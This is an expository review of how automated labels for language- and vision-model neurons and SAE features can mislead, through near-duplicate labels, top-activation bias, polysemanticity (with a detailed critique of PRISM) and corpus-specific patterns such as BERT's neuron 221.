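A fair count would therefore have to compare the labels' meanings. Some labels are certainly near-duplicates. For example, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists one feature for "mathematical expressions and notations" and another for "mathematical symbols and constructs used in equations". But a few examples don't show how common near-duplicates are.

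Huang and colleagues report that each layer usually has several neurons with similar labels, and they tested whether such neurons respond to the same thing. For each label, they trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activations whether a text fits the label. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.73 using the 16 neurons with the most similar labels, and 0.69 using 16 random neurons. So most of the similarly labeled neurons probably contributed little information about the concept they supposedly shared.

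### Whether longer labels help

Labels repeat because the people and models that write them rely on a small stock of familiar categories. The obvious way to separate features with the same label is to say more about each one, and McCann argues that labels as short as the hand-written ones, which averaged three words, make collisions inevitable. However, a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences. If only one in a thousand made sense, that would still be enough for a million features.

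A longer label is not necessarily more specific. One feature consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while Meng and colleagues' model labeled it "forever".

Extra words can also mislead. In the tests by Boggust and colleagues, labels from the method adapted from Paulo and colleagues had a median length of 139 characters, compared with 41 for the structured notation. One of the long labels included the explanation that "expected to" is often used to indicate anticipation. A participant therefore offered a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. Short labels can omit needed context. The structured label for a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences named only the days, and many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely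 activated the feature.

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged three of 50 machine-written labels to be unclear or too wordy. One took 89 words to list days and time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. They also found that careful labels can score badly. An expert's label that covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59% on detection, while the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Over 27 features, the experts' labels averaged 58%, while those from EleutherAI's pipeline averaged 85%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer is bad at applying labels with qualifications, though some of the experts' labels may have been worse. If they are right, choosing labels by score will favour short, generic ones, which neighbouring features are more likely to share.

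Another option is to show the explainer near misses, as Ma and colleagues do for text. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision models by pairing each activating image with a similar one that activates the neuron only weakly. A neuron that responds to cartons might be labelled "cat" if many of its top images show cats in cartons, and pictures of cats without cartons help correct this. The paper reports more specific and more faithful labels. However, the method chooses contrasting images by content, not by which other neurons fire on them, so it separates neighbouring neurons only incidentally.

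## Labels that fit only the strongest activations

A label can fit all of a feature's strongest activations but few of its weaker ones. Like any label that is too narrow, it has low recall, but it gets steadily less accurate as the activations weaken. By contrast, the label "black cat" for a cat neuron leaves out tabby cats whether they activate the neuron strongly or weakly. Most readers will take the label "snow" to mean that the text is about snow whenever the feature fires, when that may be true only if the feature fires strongly.

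### How the strongest examples mislead

The error comes from the choice of examples. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure close to OpenAI's. They ran 50,000 text fragments through a small model, took the 20 on which a feature fired most strongly, and showed GPT-4 five of them. All five therefore came from the top 0.04% of fragments. Such fragments tend to resemble each other, because a feature often fires most strongly on one particular kind of input.

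Suppose that a feature fires on 10,000 texts, at one of three strengths, and that the explainer labels it "recipes".

| Activation | Texts | Texts that fit "recipes" | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 900 | 630 | 70% |
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,530 | 25% |

The 20 strongest texts are all recipes, so the label looks perfect, but it fits only a quarter of the 10,000 texts that activate the feature (a recall of 0.25). Showing the explainer 100 of the strongest texts would not help, since those are all recipes too. Twenty texts drawn at random from the 10,000 would include about 15 that don't fit the label, and the chance that all 20 would fit is about one in a trillion.

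Hiding weak activations has the same effect as leaving out weakly activating texts. In one demonstration, EleutherAI gave the explainer only activations above 70% of the feature's maximum. In the example of 10,000 texts, this cutoff would leave 100. Researchers reported in 2026 that over 98% of activations lie in the lower ranges, where they also look noisier, so the example is not extreme.

### Top-and-random and random-only scores

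The 2023 scoring method did little to expose the problem. It tested each label on the texts that activated the feature most strongly and on only five random texts, and a random text rarely activates a given feature. If the "recipes" feature activates on 1% of texts, five random texts have only about a 5% chance of including at least one that activates it. Nearly all the activations in the test are therefore strong ones, which the label fits.

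Bills and colleagues also scored labels on random texts alone. These scores were generally low and fell further in deeper layers, while the top-and-random scores were more encouraging, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Their reasons for reporting top-and-random scores are that neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample is unrepresentative, and that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description. A top-and-random score gives some idea of how well the method would work if researchers had solved polysemanticity.

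*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) adds that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, so it tends to accept labels that are too broad. The test texts also include few weak activations, so the scoring can miss errors in both directions.

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison for SAE features. Random-only scores were again much lower than top-and-random scores, although the features still did better than alternatives such as random directions. Part of the drop comes from the test's small sample. Ten fragments of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, which probably include no strong activations for any but the most common features. Cunningham and colleagues expect such samples to underestimate the true correlation. A low random-only score may mean that the label fails on weak activations,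 or that the sample had too little activity to measure.

One of their labels avoids the problem by mentioning activation strength. It describes a feature that fires on the number "5" and has "moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns". GPT-4 could describe the weaker activations because it received the activation of every token in each fragment. The label scored 0.57, the highest of the paper's five examples.

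### Sampling from the whole range

The obvious remedy is to show the explainer weaker examples too. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2023, using 49 examples from different parts of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues later measured how much this helps by labelling more than 500 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B from the strongest examples, random activating examples, or examples drawn from each part of the range. They tested every label on 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that don't. The table gives the median scores.

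| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (label taken from another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The embedding score uses a small model to turn the label and the texts into vectors and rank the texts by their similarity to the label.

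Labels made from the strongest examples did slightly worse on fuzzing and detection than labels made from examples sampled from each part of the activation range. Their advantage over random labels was about 15% smaller on fuzzing and 9% smaller on detection. They had the highest embedding scores, perhaps because a short label about one topic is easier to match with texts on that topic.

The labels differ more in how they fail than in their median scores. Labels made from the strongest examples were more concise and specific. They were better at rejecting inactive texts but worse at recognising active ones, and these differences partly cancel out in a combined score. All the labels became less accurate on weaker activations, but those made from the strongest examples got worse faster. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not have shown this.

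Sampling more widely also produced some labels that fit the strongest examples less well, and some, like the one for the food feature, that were too broad to be useful.

EleutherAI had found much the same in 2024 with SAEs for GPT-2. Labels made from the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples were narrow, and scored lower than labels made from a sample of all activating examples. EleutherAI notes that this makes sense, because an explainer should do better when its examples come from the same distribution as the test, so the result depends on how the test is built. These tests gave an activation of 1 the same weight as an activation of 8, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the weak activations are.

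### Different concepts at different strengths

A neuron's weaker activations sometimes follow a different concept from its strongest ones. The clearest examples come from image models, where researchers can compare a neuron's activations with large sets of labelled pictures. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and described each range separately. Each description was a combination of three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not". A search program chose the combination that best matched the parts of the images where the neuron's activation fell in that range. Earlier methods of this type had used only the top 0.5% of activations.

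One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges of activation. Another responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as activation rose, a pattern La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Weak activations often fell on general things such as buildings or sky, and strong ones on particular objects. The weak activations also tended to cover the area around those objects. A label based on the strongest activations would name only one of the windmill neuron's three unrelated concepts, while for the street neuron it would just be too specific.

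La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across their full range of activations. An earlier study that covered only the highest activations found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective, and different people made the two counts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing when it fires strongly and to dog-like animals when it fires weakly. Existing labelling methods found only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, with further terms for whatever else activates it. They fit the weights to activations across the whole range, from weak to strong. On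 new images, the sums' predictions correlated with the real activations of ResNet-50 neurons at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Part of the gain may come from using several concepts where earlier methods used one.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined single entries in a language model's list of numbers for a text, which they also call neurons. They gave Llama-3.2-3B short news items in four categories. Items near the bottom of one neuron's activation range included sports and world news. Items near the middle were about computer chips and other technology, and items near the top mixed technology with business, such as a subscription plan for Wi-Fi. An explainer shown only the top items could easily have labeled it a neuron for technology companies.

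The evidence for these shifts is weaker than for the image models. The paper shows three items for each part of the range, and many of them mix categories. Haider and colleagues show more generally that each category's activations form a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre. These distributions overlap little for the neurons that respond most strongly to a category, but much more for other neurons.

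*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) develops an approach that sorts the strongest examples by meaning. This does not help much when a neuron or feature responds to different concepts at different activation strengths, because those examples may not include the concept that activates it more weakly.

### Whether a label may leave out weak activations

One defense of labels based on the strongest examples is that weak activations are mostly noise. This is plausible because a model represents more concepts than its activation vector has entries, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A text that strongly activates one feature can then slightly activate unrelated ones. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the combined interference should have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so a real feature should stand out through rare, very strong activations. In their data, features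 with more lopsided activations got better scores, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

EleutherAI found that weak activations tended to be less related to what the feature seemed to represent, especially in smaller SAEs. La Rosa and colleagues found that the lowest of five activation ranges had no specific concept in 93% of neurons. The description for that range was usually a list of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", which their method also produces for an untrained network. The share of neurons with no specific concept was 37% in the second-lowest range and 1% or less in the top three. Much of the weakest activity in these neurons may therefore be noise, but activity in the middle of the range is not.

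Noise is only one reason to leave weak activations out of a label. They could follow a clear pattern and still have little effect on the model. An SAE feature adds its activation times a fixed direction to the reconstruction, so an activation of 1 adds an eighth as much as an activation of 8. Weak activations can still matter in total, because there are so many of them. In the "recipes" example, the share of the feature's activity that fits the label depends on how one measures it:

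- counting every activating text equally: 2,530 / 10,000 ≈ 25%
- weighting each text by its activation: 5,120 / 13,400 ≈ 38%
- weighting each text by the square of its activation: 18,280 / 29,800 ≈ 61%

Squares are relevant because SAE training measures reconstruction error in squares. Even by that measure, the label misses 39% of the feature's activity.

The training method may also affect the amount of noise. The formula for Gemma Scope 2 gives every non-zero activation the same penalty, which discourages weak activations that barely improve the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the activation, so weak activations are penalized only slightly. Their SAEs should therefore have more noise among the weak activations, which would make the reply more convincing for those SAEs.

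Oikarinen and Weng switched off one neuron at a time in ResNet-50 and recorded how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly, which are all that one popular labelling method uses, accounted for an average of 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 15 had about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images were too few to make up much of the total.

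This is good evidence that the strongest examples are not enough to explain an image neuron, but the total includes both helpful and harmful changes, so noise that disturbs the output would also add to it. The result also can't be applied directly to SAE features, because a feature is zero on most texts and adds nothing to the reconstruction there, so its effect could be spread over far fewer inputs.

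A researcher could test whether a feature's weak activations matter by setting those below some cut-off to zero and leaving the stronger ones alone. If the model's predictions on a large sample of ordinary text hardly change, the label can safely leave out the weak activations. The total change matters more than the change on a typical text, since many small effects can add up. The researcher could also write a separate label for the weak activations and test whether it can distinguish new weakly activating texts from inactive ones. Success would show that the weak activations have a pattern, but failure would be less informative because the explainer might have missed the pattern.

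Bills and colleagues had a related test, called ablation scoring. It replaces a neuron's real activations with those predicted from the label and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is

1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

so a perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. If weak activations had little effect, a label that predicted only the strong ones could still score well. On random text, most of the 2023 labels scored close to 0, as Oikarinen and Weng report. In their own tests on ResNet-50, labels from earlier methods averaged about 0.02 or less, and their weighted sums reached 0.07. These scores count against the reply, but not decisively, since a label that predicts the strong activations badly would also score near 0.

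In a more recent experiment, Haider and colleagues found the range that contained nearly all of a neuron's activations for each news category. They then set activations to zero only within that range, for 30% of the neurons in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on the chosen category fell from 1.00 to about 0.07, the same as when they set those neurons to zero everywhere. Accuracy on the other categories fell to 0.52, compared with 0.34 when the neurons were zero everywhere, so activations outside a category's range affect the output. They report a similar pattern for SAE features. But a category's range can lie anywhere in a neuron's distribution of activations, so the experiment does not isolate the weak ones.

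Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) that judging labels for image neurons only on the strongest inputs gives unreliable results, so they measure the correlation over all inputs. In the supplement, however, Oikarinen suggests that the strongest inputs may describe SAE features better than they describe neurons, because SAE features are more likely to have a single meaning. Paulo and colleagues' results only partly support this conjecture. For SAE features, they found that the strongest examples gave labels nearly as good as a wider sample did, but those labels still lost accuracy fastest on weak activations.

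If nobody has tested the weak activations, a label could include the range of activations it was made from. In the example, "recipes" has a recall of 0.25 for all activations and 0.73 for activations of 4 or more. Someone using the feature to find recipes could ignore activations below 4. Taking an activation of 1 to mean that the text is a recipe would be wrong four times out of five.

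## One label for several meanings

A polysemantic neuron or feature can respond to unrelated kinds of input, even among the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines the opposite, a monosemantic feature, as one that activates on a single coherent concept. A short label can describe a monosemantic feature well, but a label for a polysemantic one usually leaves out a meaning or covers them all with a vague phrase.

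Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they have several meanings, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share them. Researchers call this superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples in language models of both superposition and neurons with a single meaning.

SAEs are supposed to separate concepts that share a neuron, but *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that the SAEs with the best sparsity and reconstruction are routinely polysemantic. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE with a limited number of features can lower its reconstruction error by using one feature for both. An explainer may then miss the second concept, because many of the activating texts contain both. The paper also tested common metrics for comparing SAEs, and none clearly tracked polysemanticity.

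Feature splitting is almost the reverse of polysemanticity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes it as a broad unit in a small SAE becoming several more specific units in a larger one. Each of these units needs a label that distinguishes it from the others, rather than the multiple labels that a polysemantic feature needs.

### When mixed examples have one meaning

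A feature with a single meaning can produce a list of activating examples with no obvious common theme, so such a list does not prove that the feature is polysemantic. Sometimes the meanings are in fact unrelated, as with the image neuron that La Rosa and colleagues found to respond to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

A neuron that seems to have several meanings may have one abstract meaning with varied instances. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with three groups of activating text: common words with altered spelling or added accents, irregular strings of characters, and odd runs of vowels or consonants. The paper presents these as distinct meanings, but "unusual spelling" would cover all three.

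A feature that seems to have several meanings may also have just one, plus noise. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The feature fires strongly on the word "terrestrial". It also fires weakly on "aquatic" when both words appear in a list of habitats, but this is probably spillover from "terrestrial" rather than a second meaning.

New texts can help separate these cases. A researcher could test "unusual spelling" with words written backwards, assuming the original examples had none. If the neuron fires, that supports the abstract meaning. If it fires only on the three original kinds of text, three labels would be better. For the "terrestrial" feature, the obvious test is a text that contains "aquatic" but not "terrestrial".

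### What a single label leaves out

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 texts in a corpus of a million, 700 about tides and 300 about tax deadlines. The label "recurring events" covers both topics, but it also fits 49,000 texts that don't activate the feature.

| Label | Texts that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tides | 700 | 700 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
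| recurring events | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| tides or tax deadlines | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If 70% of the activating texts are about tides and the rest are about another topic, an explainer given five random texts has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing only tides, while one given 40 will almost certainly see both topics. But a prompt that forbids listing interpretations, as Paulo and colleagues' does, still encourages the explainer to ignore the less common topic or look for a phrase that covers both.

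When a feature is rare, balanced accuracy barely penalises a broad label, so it gives "recurring events" a higher score than "tides". The gap would be smaller if the scorer did not classify tides or tax deadlines as recurring events.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, who developed the labelling method PRISM, warn in their slides for *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that single labels create an "illusion of monosemanticity". For example, when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o draft explanations for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, one draft was about words such as "Calculate", another about the start of comments or lines of code, and a third about incomplete or faulty code. Someone who saw only one draft would have no reason to suspect the others. Han and colleagues note that different language models often give divergent explanations of the same SAE feature. Some of that disagreement may come from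 each model choosing a different meaning, though unreliable explainers would disagree too.

### How PRISM works

PRISM gives each neuron or feature five labels:

1. It runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the model and averages the unit's activation over each excerpt. It then takes 1,000 excerpts from between the 99th and 100th percentiles of these averages, at evenly spaced percentiles.
2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors.
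3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes one short label for the cluster.

The vectors represent whole excerpts, so the clusters mostly reflect the texts' topics rather than the tokens that activate the unit. A neuron that fires on one common word in all kinds of text could therefore end up with five clusters on five topics.

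PRISM also measures how much the five labels differ. It turns each label into a vector e and averages the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

score = (1/10) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Kopf and colleagues call this the polysemanticity score, although a low score means that the unit is more polysemantic.

Kopf and colleagues' main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI listed in 2023 as "possibly monosemantic". They report three of its PRISM labels, along with the average activation in each cluster. The last column shows the chance that a new text written to fit the label activates the neuron more than a random text does.

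| Label | Average activation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Indefinite articles before nouns for events, times, groups, places and objects | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The neuron might respond only to "a" and "an", even though the three labels look unrelated and all predict activation almost perfectly. Indefinite articles are common in expressions of time and quantity, such as "a week" or "a dozen", and in personal stories. Texts written to fit any of the three labels would then activate the neuron, and the cluster about articles would probably have the highest average activation, as it does. Personal stories written without "a" or "an" would be a better test. If the neuron still fired on them, the case for a second meaning would be much stronger.

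### PRISM against single labels

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with several single-label methods on about 60 neurons or features from each of four sets. For each label, they had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then compared the unit's average activation on these texts with its average on 1,000 random texts, and again reported the AUC.

The rival labels came from OpenAI's 2023 release, Neuronpedia, the research lab Transluce, and a method called Output-Centric, which also uses a feature's effect on the model's output. The table shows the best of these for each set.

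| Units | Best rival | Rival's AUC | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | Transluce | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | Output-Centric | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | Neuronpedia | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM is ahead on neurons in both GPT-2 XL and Llama, level on GPT-2 small features and behind on Gemma Scope features when judged by its best label. The lead is clear for GPT-2 XL, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, but less clear for Llama, where they do. PRISM is level on GPT-2 XL and behind everywhere else when judged by its average label. On Gemma Scope, texts written from its labels activated the features less than random texts did.

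The comparison also included MaxAct, which puts the five strongest excerpts into PRISM's prompt and asks for a single label. MaxAct had an AUC of 0.54 on Llama and 0.60 on Gemma Scope, both higher than the average PRISM label's. A different Gemini model wrote its labels, so it isn't a perfect control. MaxAct's published figures for GPT-2 XL are identical to those for GPT-2 small, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to judge PRISM's strongest result.

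Kopf and colleagues conclude that descriptions of neurons are more reliable than descriptions of SAE features. But Neuronpedia's single labels did about as well on Gemma Scope features as the best single labels did on neurons, so PRISM may be part of the problem. Its sampling seems poorly suited to features that rarely fire. If a feature is active in 0.1% of excerpts, only about 100 of the 1,000 excerpts sampled from the top 1% will activate it, but the other 900 will still influence the clusters.

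### The advantage of having five attempts

The best of five labels will usually beat a single label even if clustering does nothing useful. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels belonging to other neurons, the average AUC was 0.52, but the best of five reached 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels, which were written for the right neurons. With labels written from random sentences, the best of five reached 0.68.

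The Llama results have the same problem. Texts generated from the average PRISM label activated the neuron more than random texts did, on average, for 51% of neurons, compared with 82% for the best label. Choosing the best of five labels would raise the figure even if each label succeeded only by chance, just as five coin tosses include at least one head 97% of the time.

Kopf and colleagues also varied the number of clusters for GPT-2 XL:

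| Clusters | Best label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

They explain this as a trade-off. More clusters isolate more specific patterns, which improves the best label, but they also break up coherent patterns, which makes the average worse. The explanation for the worse average is plausible. The improvement in the best label is harder to interpret, because the best of ten labels would beat a single label anyway. A fairer test would be to generate five labels from five random subsets of the same excerpts, without clustering, and compare the best of these with the best of PRISM's five.

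Even with one cluster, PRISM scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's labels. So much of its lead on GPT-2 XL probably comes from its choice of excerpts and newer explainer rather than from the extra labels.

The average score across the five labels is arguably the more relevant measure. If a neuron really has five meanings, texts written from each label should activate it, and the average should be high. But neither measure tests PRISM's main purpose, which is to find meanings that a single label leaves out. A label that names only the dominant meaning can get a perfect AUC, because every text written from it activates the neuron. A test of coverage would take new texts that activate the neuron and count how many fit at least one of the five labels. It would also need a control, because five vague labels could fit nearly any text.

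### Five clusters for every feature

K-means with k = 5 always returns five clusters, even for a feature with one meaning. Kopf and colleagues reply that the labels for such a feature will be similar and the score will be high. For example, all five labels for one Gemma Scope feature referred to time and differed only in context.

As a check on the PRISM score, seven participants read the clusters for eight features, wrote their own labels and rated how similar these were. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, their average rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. Two Gemma Scope features with high PRISM scores got human ratings of 0.90 and 0.80. This suggests that the score measures the similarity of labels reasonably well. But the participants read the same clusters as Gemini, so if k-means had split one meaning into five topics, both would probably have described five topics.

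One feature from an SAE for GPT-2 small has a PRISM label about International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis, and another about "a person's name containing 'ib'". These topics have little in common, but "IBM", "fibrosis" and the name all contain the letters "ib", so the labels may well be presenting a single spelling pattern as several meanings.

Clusters can also contain several topics. One label for a GPT-2 XL cluster was "Infants, food, and crafting", which is hardly a single concept.

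Low similarity can also be a sign of bad labels. For Llama neurons, the five labels were often almost as dissimilar as labels taken at random from different neurons. Kopf and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to more diverse concepts. But their labels had an average AUC of 0.52, so many may be wrong, and wrong labels would also differ from each other. The labels for Gemma Scope features were the most similar but had the lowest AUC.

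### Meanings outside the top percentile

PRISM samples more widely than methods that use only a handful of the strongest excerpts. In two of the three GPT-2 XL layers that Kopf and colleagues checked, the 99th-percentile excerpt's activation was always at least 15% of the maximum. In the third, it was generally lower but never below 5%. The sample can therefore include some fairly weak activations. But PRISM gives the explainer only the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, so the explainer will usually miss a weaker meaning unless it has its own cluster.

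Kopf and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL with excerpts from each quarter of the activation range to see whether the rest of the range matters. In the top quarter, the best label had an AUC of 0.85 and the average was 0.65, the same as for the top 1%. In the lower three quarters, the best label scored between 0.69 and 0.74 and the average was between 0.53 and 0.56, only slightly more than labels taken from other neurons.

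They interpret this as a link between activation strength and label quality, but the test itself favours labels for strong activations. A text at the 60th percentile activates a neuron more strongly than about 60% of random texts do, so even a perfect label for such texts would have an AUC of only about 0.6. The results therefore can't show whether the weaker activations have meanings of their own.

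Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters may miss some concepts, including important ones, and that no label can reflect patterns absent from the corpus. They suggest studying other numbers of clusters and other clustering techniques.

### Later methods with several labels

Later methods check each proposed meaning against activations, which PRISM does only when it evaluates its labels. SAGE gives GPT-5 ten excerpts from Neuronpedia that strongly activate an SAE feature, and GPT-5 writes four possible explanations of the feature. For each explanation, SAGE writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, runs it through the model being studied, and uses the result to accept, reject or revise the explanation. If several non-overlapping explanations remain, SAGE treats the feature as polysemantic.

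Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten random features from each of four layers in each of three models. Generative accuracy, which measures whether texts written from the explanation activate the feature, averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the explanation predicts activations on other texts, averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. Predictive accuracy is probably the better measure of SAGE's advantage, because SAGE revises its explanations using much the same test as generative accuracy.

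Much of the improvement may also come from more precise boundaries. In one example, Neuronpedia's label covered English contractions ending in "n't", but SAGE found that the feature fires on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". This corrects a label that was too broad but doesn't reveal a second meaning. The structured labels of Ma and colleagues are also designed to make this kind of correction.

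NeuronScope explains a neuron without fixing the number of meanings in advance. GPT-4o drafts explanations from excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and splits them into simple statements, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm then groups similar statements. GPT-4o rewrites one statement from each group for up to five rounds, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations.

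Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model. NeuronScope found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only two or three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In every layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.05 to 0.10 higher with the rewriting than when NeuronScope skipped it. This shows that the rewriting helps, but not that several labels predict activations better than one.

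NeuronScope's count of meanings is also doubtful, because the method groups statements about the texts rather than the texts themselves. For the neuron whose first drafts mentioned calculation, comments and faulty code, it produced six final explanations. Three involve the symbol "#" or the start of a comment, and none of the six mentions calculation. So the method may have counted one meaning several times and missed another.

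Splitting can make a good label worse. An existing label for another Llama neuron described the names of particular US cities, including Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope replaced it with three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. Rolla is also a university town, so the single label "US university towns" may be enough.

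## Patterns that come from the dataset

A label can describe a neuron or feature accurately throughout one corpus but not in another. Tests on new excerpts from the same corpus won't reveal this, because those excerpts contain the same kinds of text.

Precision and recall depend on the corpus as well as the label. Suppose a feature fires on every English mention of a living room but on no French ones, and its label is "mentions of living rooms". In a corpus with 990 English mentions and 10 French ones, the label has a precision of 0.99. In a corpus with 500 of each, its precision is 0.50, although the feature and the label are the same.

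### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took the final layer's list of 768 numbers for a special token at the start. Researchers often use this list as a summary of the whole sentence. The team called each position in the list a neuron and looked at the sentences for which its value was highest.

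Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus, but never the same one:

- Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton.
- Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940.
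- Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

An explainer given examples from only one of these corpora could easily have written a confident label, and more examples from the same corpus would probably have supported it.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 random sentences from Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712. Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three of the ten shared. Some sets were the top ten for a random neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 numbers), and some were ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

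| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, but this average may be based on very few neurons. The 25 neuron sets include only five from Quora, so at most five neurons can have a set from every corpus.

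### Why the random directions matter most

Neuron 221 could be polysemantic, with a different meaning prominent in each corpus. That kind of explanation is less plausible for random directions, because there is no reason to think that BERT represents a concept with an arbitrary mixture of its 768 numbers. Yet the top sentences for random directions had patterns as often as the top sentences for neurons did. The patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons.

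A pattern is evidence that a neuron represents something only if patterns are more common for neurons than for randomly chosen directions. Here the rates are 80% for neurons and 82% for random directions, a ratio of about 0.98, so finding a pattern is almost no evidence that a direction is special. Because the samples are small, the true rates could be anywhere from about 60% to 90% for neurons and 65% to 90% for random directions, so a moderate difference is possible. Both rates are clearly far above the rate for random sentences.

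*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that such patterns alone are weak evidence about how a model represents things. It also describes a similar control for SAEs, in which researchers kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Where the patterns come from

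Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes: the corpora are very different from each other, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

It helps to picture each sentence as a dot on a map, with similar sentences near each other. A neuron is an arrow across the map, and its activation on a sentence depends on how far the dot lies in the arrow's direction. The top ten sentences are the ten dots that lie furthest that way. A concept such as mathematics could appear on this map in three ways:

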